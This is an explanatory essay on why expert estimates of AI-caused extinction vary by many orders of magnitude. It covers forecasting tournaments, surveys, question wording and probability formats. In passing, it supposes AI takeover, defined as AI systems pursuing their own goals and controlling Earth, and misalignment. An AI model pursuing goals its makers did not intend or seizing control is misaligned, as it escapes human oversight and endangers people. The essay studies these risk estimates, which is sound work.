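# Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe differ by many orders of magnitude

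## How far apart the estimates lie

Many people who work on artificial intelligence or forecasting have estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. These estimates, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", vary enormously. In 2022, 88 forecasters with strong track records estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the AI specialists who took the same question gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. In the autumn of 2026, prominent researchers' public answers still ranged from more than 10% within a decade to no worry at all.

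Percentages are a poor tool for a gap that size, so it helps to begin with the units.

### Probability, odds and orders of magnitude

A probability runs from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something certain. Odds restate a probability p as p/(1 − p), the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. For rare events, the odds and the probability are almost equal (1% has odds of 1 to 99). Near certainty, the odds are much larger than the probability, with 90% giving odds of 9 to 1 and 99.99% giving odds of 9,999 to 1.

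An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates are n orders apart when the larger is 10ⁿ times the smaller. For example, 1% is 10,000 (10⁴) times one in a million, so those two estimates are four orders apart. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders.

A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same amount of space, so the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 is as large as the step from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary chart from 0 to 100%, all estimates under 1% are bunched together near zero, and much of the disagreement about AI extinction falls within that range.

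### The 2022 tournament

The main source of individual answers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within roughly two years. The rest were experts in AI, nuclear war or extinction risk generally.

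Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The institute could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used what it calls reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer those predictions came. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also mentions bonuses for persuasive reasons, though few people changed their minds.

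The question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by a given year. Hadshar reports these medians for the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who answered. A median is the answer with half the group above it and half below. The last two columns are calculated from these medians by division.

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
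|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 200 | 2.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) | 1.1% (about 1 in 90) | 37 | 1.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) | 3% (about 1 in 33) | 8 | 0.9 |

The two groups can correctly be said to differ eightfold or two-hundredfold, because the ratio between their estimates depends on the date being forecast. The ratio shrinks for later dates partly because the estimates rise and no probability can exceed 100%, which leaves less room for large ratios. The gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. That gap probably matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, while the ratio is more useful for working out how differently the two groups reason.

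The date also affects the estimates more than the choice of group does, so an estimate without a deadline is nearly useless for comparison. Between 2030 and 2100, the superforecasters' median rises 3,800-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the two groups at any date in the table.

The experts' 3% comes from a particular set of people, and AI researchers at large might answer differently. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The same reader suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange conclusions, though this is untested. Another reader quoted the full study's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a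 movement with a long interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### The spread inside each group

Medians leave out most of the disagreement. In the raw answers, the distances within each group dwarf the distance between the groups.

The superforecasters' answers for 2100 span about eleven orders of magnitude, the factor of 100 billion mentioned above. Of the 29 AI experts, 27 gave answers for that year spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, a range of about three orders, and the other two gave far lower ones. For 2030, though, the 29 experts' answers span about ten orders. The same pattern appears among the 15 participants who specialised in extinction risk in general. Their answers are within an order or two of one another for 2100 but far apart for the near term.

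So a figure like "ten orders of magnitude" should come with a group and a date. It fits the AI experts' estimates for 2030 but is badly wrong for their estimates for 2100. It is not clear why the estimates differ more for the nearer date. One plausible reason is that most participants gave very small probabilities for 2030, and hardly anyone has practice in distinguishing one in a hundred thousand from one in a hundred million.

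The gap of eleven orders of magnitude is also a range, so it depends entirely on the two most extreme answers. Among the superforecasters and domain experts combined, excluding the seven who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers for 2100 run from about one in a million to 37%. That is still a large disagreement, but at between five and six orders of magnitude it is about half the full range.

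Two other measures depend less on the extremes, and both start by replacing each answer with its base-ten logarithm. If five people answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the logarithms are −6, −4, −3, −2 and −1.

- The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the answer three quarters of the way up. Here it runs from −4 to −2, which makes two orders: the person at the upper quartile gives a probability 100 times that of the person at the lower.
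- The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Take each logarithm's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Here it comes to 1.7 orders. When the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so a standard deviation of 2 puts two thirds of people within a factor of 100 of the centre, in either direction.

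The second measure, the standard deviation, can't be calculated when an answer is exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. If the most sceptical of the five people answers 0 instead of 0.0001%, an analyst can drop that person, but the standard deviation then falls to 1.1, and the group looks more united only because its most extreme member has gone. The analyst can instead replace the zero with a tiny number, such as one in a quadrillion, but the standard deviation then jumps to 5.1, mostly because of the number chosen. The interquartile range is safer here because it stays at two orders of magnitude as long as the zero is kept at the bottom of the list. The zeros are also hard to interpret, since some participants may have thought extinction by AI was impossible, while others may have just rounded down.

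By these measures, AI is the most divisive risk in the tournament, though not by a wide margin. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction through nuclear war cluster around one in a thousand, but they also vary by several orders of magnitude, and one person gave one in a trillion. Some of the spread on AI probably comes from the difficulty of estimating the chance of extinction from any cause.

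### What a logarithmic scale distorts

Counting in powers of ten has its own drawbacks at both ends of the scale. If one person puts extinction at 50% and another at 99.99%, their probabilities differ by a factor of about two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, and nearly touch on a logarithmic chart. Their odds, 1 to 1 and 9,999 to 1, differ by about four orders of magnitude. The odds seem to describe the disagreement better, since the first person gives humanity an even chance of survival and the second gives it one chance in 10,000.

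The AI experts' answers for 2100 range from one in a thousand to 99.9%, a spread of three orders of magnitude in probability and six in odds. Part of the group's apparent closeness is therefore an effect of the scale, and the experts would look further apart on a chart of the logarithm of the odds than on the usual chart. The logarithm of the odds also treats the two ends of the scale alike, so the distance between two people is the same whether the question is about extinction or survival.

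At the bottom of the scale, counting orders of magnitude can overstate the practical importance of a disagreement. One in a million and one in a trillion are six orders apart, twice as many as separate one in a thousand from certainty, but a government that ignores every risk below one in 100,000 would ignore both. The superforecasters' estimates span eleven orders, and at least five of those lie below one in a million, where the disagreement may make little difference to what anyone does. It could still matter to some decisions, because expected deaths differ. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which might justify some spending, while a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one death.

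### Public statements in autumn 2026

AI has changed a great deal since the tournament closed, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The argument reached a mass audience in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Hubinger on the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

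On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the same interview he called a figure of only 1% foolish, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It is hard to see what rules out 1% if nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

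By mid-October Hinton's figure was 10% to 20% over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had objected that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. That is a reasonable use of a number, but dividing Hinton's 10% by a superforecaster's 0.38% treats his warning as a measurement.

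Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, has given estimates for shorter periods. He opened a lecture in Toronto on 9 November by speaking of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and said the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year".

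The two figures are compatible. A steady risk of 10% a year compounds to 27% over three years. The coin flip requires about 21% a year, but it assumes full speed, and Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk would then be well above 10%. Both figures are for takeover, which he defines as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth. He thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" in a takeover, but he gave no probability that everyone would.

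Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known sceptic. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers only to recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving. LeCun gave no number, but he had earlier said extinction by AI was less likely than extinction by asteroid, which would put it under one in a million this century.

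Estimates in the press are close together because they come mostly from people who are worried, while those who aren't tend to decline to give a figure. Hubinger, Hinton and Elon Musk are all within a small factor of one another, with Axios reporting that Musk has gone as high as 20%. Someone who read only the news would guess that experts differ by a factor of two or three, a range that leaves out nearly everyone in the lower half of the XPT.

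The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should provide better evidence of how far individuals differ today. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeated this survey of experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked participants about catastrophe, but its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians and no individual answers.

The medians alone show that the gap did not close after 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. Hubinger's figure is more than five times as high, even though it is for a worse event and a nearer deadline. The Institute's article also contrasts the experts with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. Amodei gave the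 figure to Axios, which describes it as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

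## Checking that the experts answer the same question

Amodei's 25% is for a future that goes "really, really badly", which could happen with most people still alive, so it can't be compared with a forecast of extinction without knowing what he meant. Many comparisons of p(doom) have the same flaw. Two estimates can differ without the experts disagreeing if they use different outcomes, deadlines, conditions, or definitions of what counts as caused by AI. Researchers have varied all four, and their results show roughly how much each can change an estimate.

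### The outcome

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the XPT's lead author, explains that the organisers split existential catastrophe into extinction and a catastrophe in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and that participants forecast each separately. Hadshar gives the medians for both. The ratios below divide each group's catastrophe median by its extinction median.

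| By | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Ratio to extinction | AI experts, catastrophe | Ratio to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.35% | 18 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 24 | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 6 | 12% | 4 |

Asking about catastrophe instead of extinction raises the superforecasters' median for 2100 from 0.38% to 2.13%, and their median for 2030 from 0.0001% to 0.01%. The 2030 median rises by two orders of magnitude without any change in the forecasters' views about AI. Part of the difference comes from how hard it is to kill everyone. Sceptical participants argued that the logistics would be extremely challenging, and that an AI would have little reason to go after the millions of people who live in remote places.

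Mixing up the outcomes can also hide a disagreement. The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is close to the AI experts' 3% for extinction, so anyone who compared the two without reading the definitions would conclude that the groups agree.

Estimates for milder harms are far higher. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The median expert gave a catastrophe by the same year a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly.

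The word "catastrophic" can mean any of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, uses it for outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The death of 10% of humanity would be about 800 times as many deaths. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That would be astonishing as a forecast of mass death, but it is much less so as a forecast of a $100 billion loss.

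Permanent disempowerment is harder to place on the same scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic if humanity can eventually recover and existential if it can't, and counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as existential. An AI takeover that killed nobody would then be existential without being a catastrophe in the XPT's sense, while a war that killed a billion people before humanity recovered would be a catastrophe in that sense but not existential. No fixed multiplier converts one kind of estimate into the other. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2120. That is 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, but Hadshar warns that the two are not directly comparable.

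### The deadline

The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction by 2030 and by 2100 differ by 3.6 orders of magnitude, which suggests that deadlines matter most when they are close. One reason, given in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), is that AI could end humanity by 2030 only if dangerous capabilities existed by then, somebody deployed them, and they defeated every safeguard in time.

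Public statements often have different deadlines or none. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures and Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade can't be ranked by pessimism, because Irving could give a lower figure than Hubinger for the next ten years without contradicting himself.

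Deadlines also change when people repeat estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" correctly but a few sentences later describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so changing the deadline more than doubles the estimated risk by that date.

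### The condition

A conditional estimate leaves open whether the condition will hold. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave the following estimates:

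| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the later estimates are five times as high and the one for 2030 is about twelve times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether early disasters would provoke protective measures before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

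A person's estimate with no condition should be the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each world is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the formula would be:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

Someone who accepts the figures for 2050 and gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance would answer 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Two people who accept those figures could still differ almost fivefold if one is nearly sure that progress will be rapid and the other is nearly sure it won't be.

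Something like this seems to explain part of the gap between the XPT's two groups. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
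| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The groups' estimates differ ninefold without the condition, but little more than twofold with the condition and an extra century. So a good deal of their disagreement may have been about when AGI arrives and how long the consequences take. This is only suggestive, since just over 20 AI experts answered and the follow-up questions did not define extinction.

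Many warnings, including Williams's 70%, assume that nobody intervenes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts 18 risks above 10% under business as usual, but only five of those stay above 10% if the world adopts what the study calls pragmatic mitigations.

The effect of a condition is easy to overestimate, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey used a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers but added the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The added assumption may explain some of that tenfold gap, but people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.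 Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

### What counts as caused by AI

If a terrorist group designed a virus with a chatbot's help, or a faulty AI warning system set off a nuclear war, some forecasters would attribute the deaths to AI and others to terrorism or nuclear weapons. Grey and Segerie divide AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor intended. They add that many real risks combine several of these. An estimate that covers only misalignment may be much lower than one that covers all three.

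The LEAP experts' answers give a rough upper limit on how much a broader definition of AI catastrophe could raise estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Counting every catastrophe as an AI catastrophe would therefore raise the estimate only by half. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI, so the same change would roughly triple the estimate.

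Experts who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks. Part of this dispute is about how to assign blame, so two people could disagree even if they expected the same events.

### Changing the wording at random

In most of these comparisons, the two versions of a question went either to the same people or to very different people. A cleaner test randomly divides one group between the versions. AI Impacts did this in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents also divided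 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The last column comes from the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
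| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people favour round numbers and a few different answers can shift a median from 5% to 10%. The mean is a fifth higher, which is still more than chance would usually produce with this many answers, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

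Adding a hundred-year deadline barely changed the answers. Respondents may have paid little attention to it, or thought that nearly all the danger falls within those hundred years. The second explanation fits their combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

That date depends heavily on wording too. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the year with a 50% chance moved 69 years later, to 2116. The two achievements sound almost identical, and the survey team can't fully explain the gap. Any estimate of extinction risk calculated from the expected arrival of advanced AI therefore also depends on how the question about arrival was worded.

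The medians are also weaker evidence about extinction than headlines suggest. Grace acknowledges in *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. Asking researchers what worries them most is a different question from asking how likely extinction is. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and that their answers differed greatly from the usual picture of experts fixated on existential threats. Both results can be true, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about something more likely.

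The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, but nothing equivalent seems to have replaced them. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 round were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares researchers with 241 language models on the same question, and it still takes its human figures from 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is a view about policy and can't be used as a probability estimate.

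### One person, six truthful answers

The effects of outcome, deadline and condition can combine. Take one person whose beliefs stay fixed throughout:

- The chance that advanced AI exists is 5% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.
- If it exists, the chance that humans permanently lose control is 10%.
- If they lose control, the chance that everyone dies is 20%.

The figure for 2050 is realistic, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. The other figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume that any disaster follows soon after the AI arrives.

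| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2030? | 5% × 10% × 20% | 0.1% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? | 50% × 10% × 20% | 1% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 90% × 10% × 20% | 1.8% |
| Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100? | 90% × 10% | 9% |
| If advanced AI exists, will it cause either one? | 10% | 10% |
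| If humans lose control of AI, will everyone die? | 20% | 20% |

The highest answer is 200 times the lowest, a difference of 2.3 orders of magnitude. A newspaper would present this person as a sceptic if it printed the 0.1%, but could group them with Hinton if it printed the 10%.

People with different beliefs can also give the same answer. Someone who is certain that advanced AI will exist by 2050, gives loss of control a 1% chance and is sure it would kill everyone also answers 1% for extinction by 2050. This person disagrees with the first on all three points. Asking about extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2050 would reveal the difference, because the first person would say 5% and the second would still say 1%.

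### Disagreement that remains

A factor of 200 is enough to explain most of the differences between figures in the press, but not the disagreement in the XPT, whose organisers asked everyone about the same outcome and the same dates. The superforecasters' answers on extinction by 2100 still spanned eleven orders of magnitude, and the two groups' medians for catastrophe by that year were nearly six times apart.

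LEAP's questions are also fixed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

People can read the same words differently. AI Impacts tried to catch this by asking test respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant, and new surveys would benefit from doing the same. Some of the XPT's spread probably comes from different ideas of what it means for AI to "cause" extinction, but two readings of "fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100" seem unlikely to produce answers a million times apart.

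## Choosing how the probability is asked for

Changing how a probability is asked for has shifted one group's median answer by a factor of 600,000. The Forecasting Research Institute put the XPT's extinction questions to 912 college graduates. When they answered in percent, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. The institute then went back to the same group, showed them examples of rare events and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median was then 1 in 30 million.

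The first figure is 600,000 times the second, a difference of 5.8 orders of magnitude. The participants had learned nothing about AI from the list of examples.

### One group, two formats

The graduates came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. Karger told 80,000 Hours that their first answers were so close to the XPT participants' that he wondered what the institute had learned by asking specialists. For the second round, the institute listed ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

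The table gives medians for extinction by 2100. The last column divides the AI figure by the figure for any cause.

| Group and format | Any cause | AI | AI as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, percent | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Graduates, 1 in X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |
| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Experts, percent | 6% | 3% | 50% |

Accounts of this test sometimes compare estimates for different risks. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes the institute's report correctly but then compares the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI. Comparing estimates for the same risk gives a fall of 5.8 orders of magnitude for AI and 5.9 for any cause, so the mistake changes little.

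At least one of the graduates' medians must be badly wrong. Even if the true probability were about 1 in 39,000, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, each would be off by a factor of almost 800.

A few extreme answers could not move a median that far unless almost half the group had already been near zero. The result differs in this respect from the "unlikelihood effect", in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the low probability of each path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

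The test has a serious weakness because the institute changed two things at once. The graduates switched from percentages to "1 in X", and they also saw a list of rare events. Separating their effects would take four groups, with each format tested both with and without the list. For the percentage format, the list could give the examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%.

Some evidence suggests that the list affected people's answers. The institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and Karger says several people chose the lowest number on whichever list they saw. They may have judged small probabilities poorly, or used the lowest number to mean "very unlikely". If they did the latter, the 1 in 30 million estimate partly reflects how low the numbers on the list went.

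### Anchors in both directions

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. titotal mentions an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Examples such as death by lightning could anchor estimates in the same way.

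Asking for a percentage may itself anchor people's answers, because everyday percentages nearly always fall between 1 and 100, and people tend to switch to odds for anything much rarer. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds, and feel that they had given the same answer. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's account, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

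The format in which experts are asked for a probability may also contribute to the gap. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. If so, someone with a given level of worry would state a higher probability as a percentage than in "1 in X" form. This effect probably accounts for at most a small part of a 600,000-fold difference.

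Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. During the same interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate because she thought stings probably killed more people than lightning. The graduates' estimates started at 2% and 5%, so comparison with almost any rare event would have lowered them.

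### Whole percents and fixed totals

Some survey formats don't let people give very small probabilities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people, mostly AI researchers, estimated the long-run effect of machines that can do most human jobs. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", in steps of 1%, so they couldn't give catastrophe a probability between 0 and 1%.

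With steps of 1%, a respondent who believed the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 had to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is ten times too high. These steps also limit how much disagreement a survey can show. Leaving zeros aside, answers can only range from 1% to 100%, so no two can differ by more than two orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers spanned eleven. This format would have reduced that range to two at most, plus many zeros, and made the group look far more united than it was.

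The fixed total may have had an effect too. The form displayed the running sum in green if it came to 100% and in red otherwise. People without a firm view may start from an even split, which with five outcomes gives each of them 20%, and the mean answer for existential catastrophe was 18%. That looks suspicious, but an even split can't be the whole explanation, because the groups differed widely:

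| Group | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 6% |

A fixed total can also lower the probability people give to disaster, because every point they give it has to come from a better outcome. This may be one reason the mean for disaster in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was lower on the fixed-total question than on the separate questions, though the wording also differed.

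"1 in X" has the opposite problem, because the answer can be arbitrarily small. titotal compares the question with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people know that Tanzania has fewer people than the largest countries and more than a microstate, which limits their guesses to a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit. It is easy to add three zeros to X, which makes the probability a thousand times smaller, and few people have any feeling for the difference.

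### Answering 5% to be humble

A person can also reach a high number by trying to be modest. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

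A forecaster makes a mistake if he treats ignorance about an event as a reason to think it fairly likely. If he gave each of 100 unrelated disasters he knew nothing about a 5% chance of happening within 50 years, he would expect five of them in that time.

titotal gives a real case as well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of somebody deliberately steering an asteroid into Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replies that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that the job would take dozens or hundreds of conspirators, and that hitting a planet is harder than missing one. These are reasons to give a low number, and they come from knowledge of the problem. A general wish to be humble would never have turned them up.

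The argument has less force against high estimates of AI risk, because geologists can correct Ed using the record of past eruptions, and there is no such record for advanced AIs. The example shows that "I don't know, so 5%" is a bad rule for rare events, but the dispute is about whether extinction by AI is a rare event. Someone who says 5% because of a particular argument about AI isn't making Ed's mistake, so a survey needs to collect people's reasons along with their numbers.

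Estimates can also spread by imitation. If a prominent thinker says 5%, titotal suggests, others may give similar estimates until 5% seems moderate. The 5% medians in the survey by Grace and colleagues may reflect imitation, humility or a preference for round numbers, or 5% may be what the median researcher actually believes.

### Whether experts are steadier

College graduates recruited online may be a poor guide to specialists. Most of the XPT's experts had thought about extinction long before the tournament, so the format may have influenced them less, and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The superforecasters' answers give this some support. Their median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, so a percentage format did not keep them above 1% when they thought the risk was lower.

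The direct evidence is missing, though. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. What exists is a few smaller signs that experts are not immune:

- The medical specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) marked their estimates on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable with it, and seemed to space their marks so that they looked pleasing.
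- In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated risks for a series of tasks in order of difficulty. Some reported an urge to raise the probability with each new task.

Both effects are far smaller than six orders of magnitude, but a much smaller shift would still matter. Lowering the AI experts' 3% by one order of magnitude would give 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

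Both groups answered the same questions in the same format, so the format could have created the gap between them only by affecting one group more than the other. It could explain more of the spread within each group. Two superforecasters who both consider extinction "extremely unlikely" may turn those words into numbers differently, with one writing 0.1% and the other 0.0000001%, six orders of magnitude lower. Nobody has measured how much of the eleven-order spread arises this way, but it seems likely to account for much of the part below one in a million.

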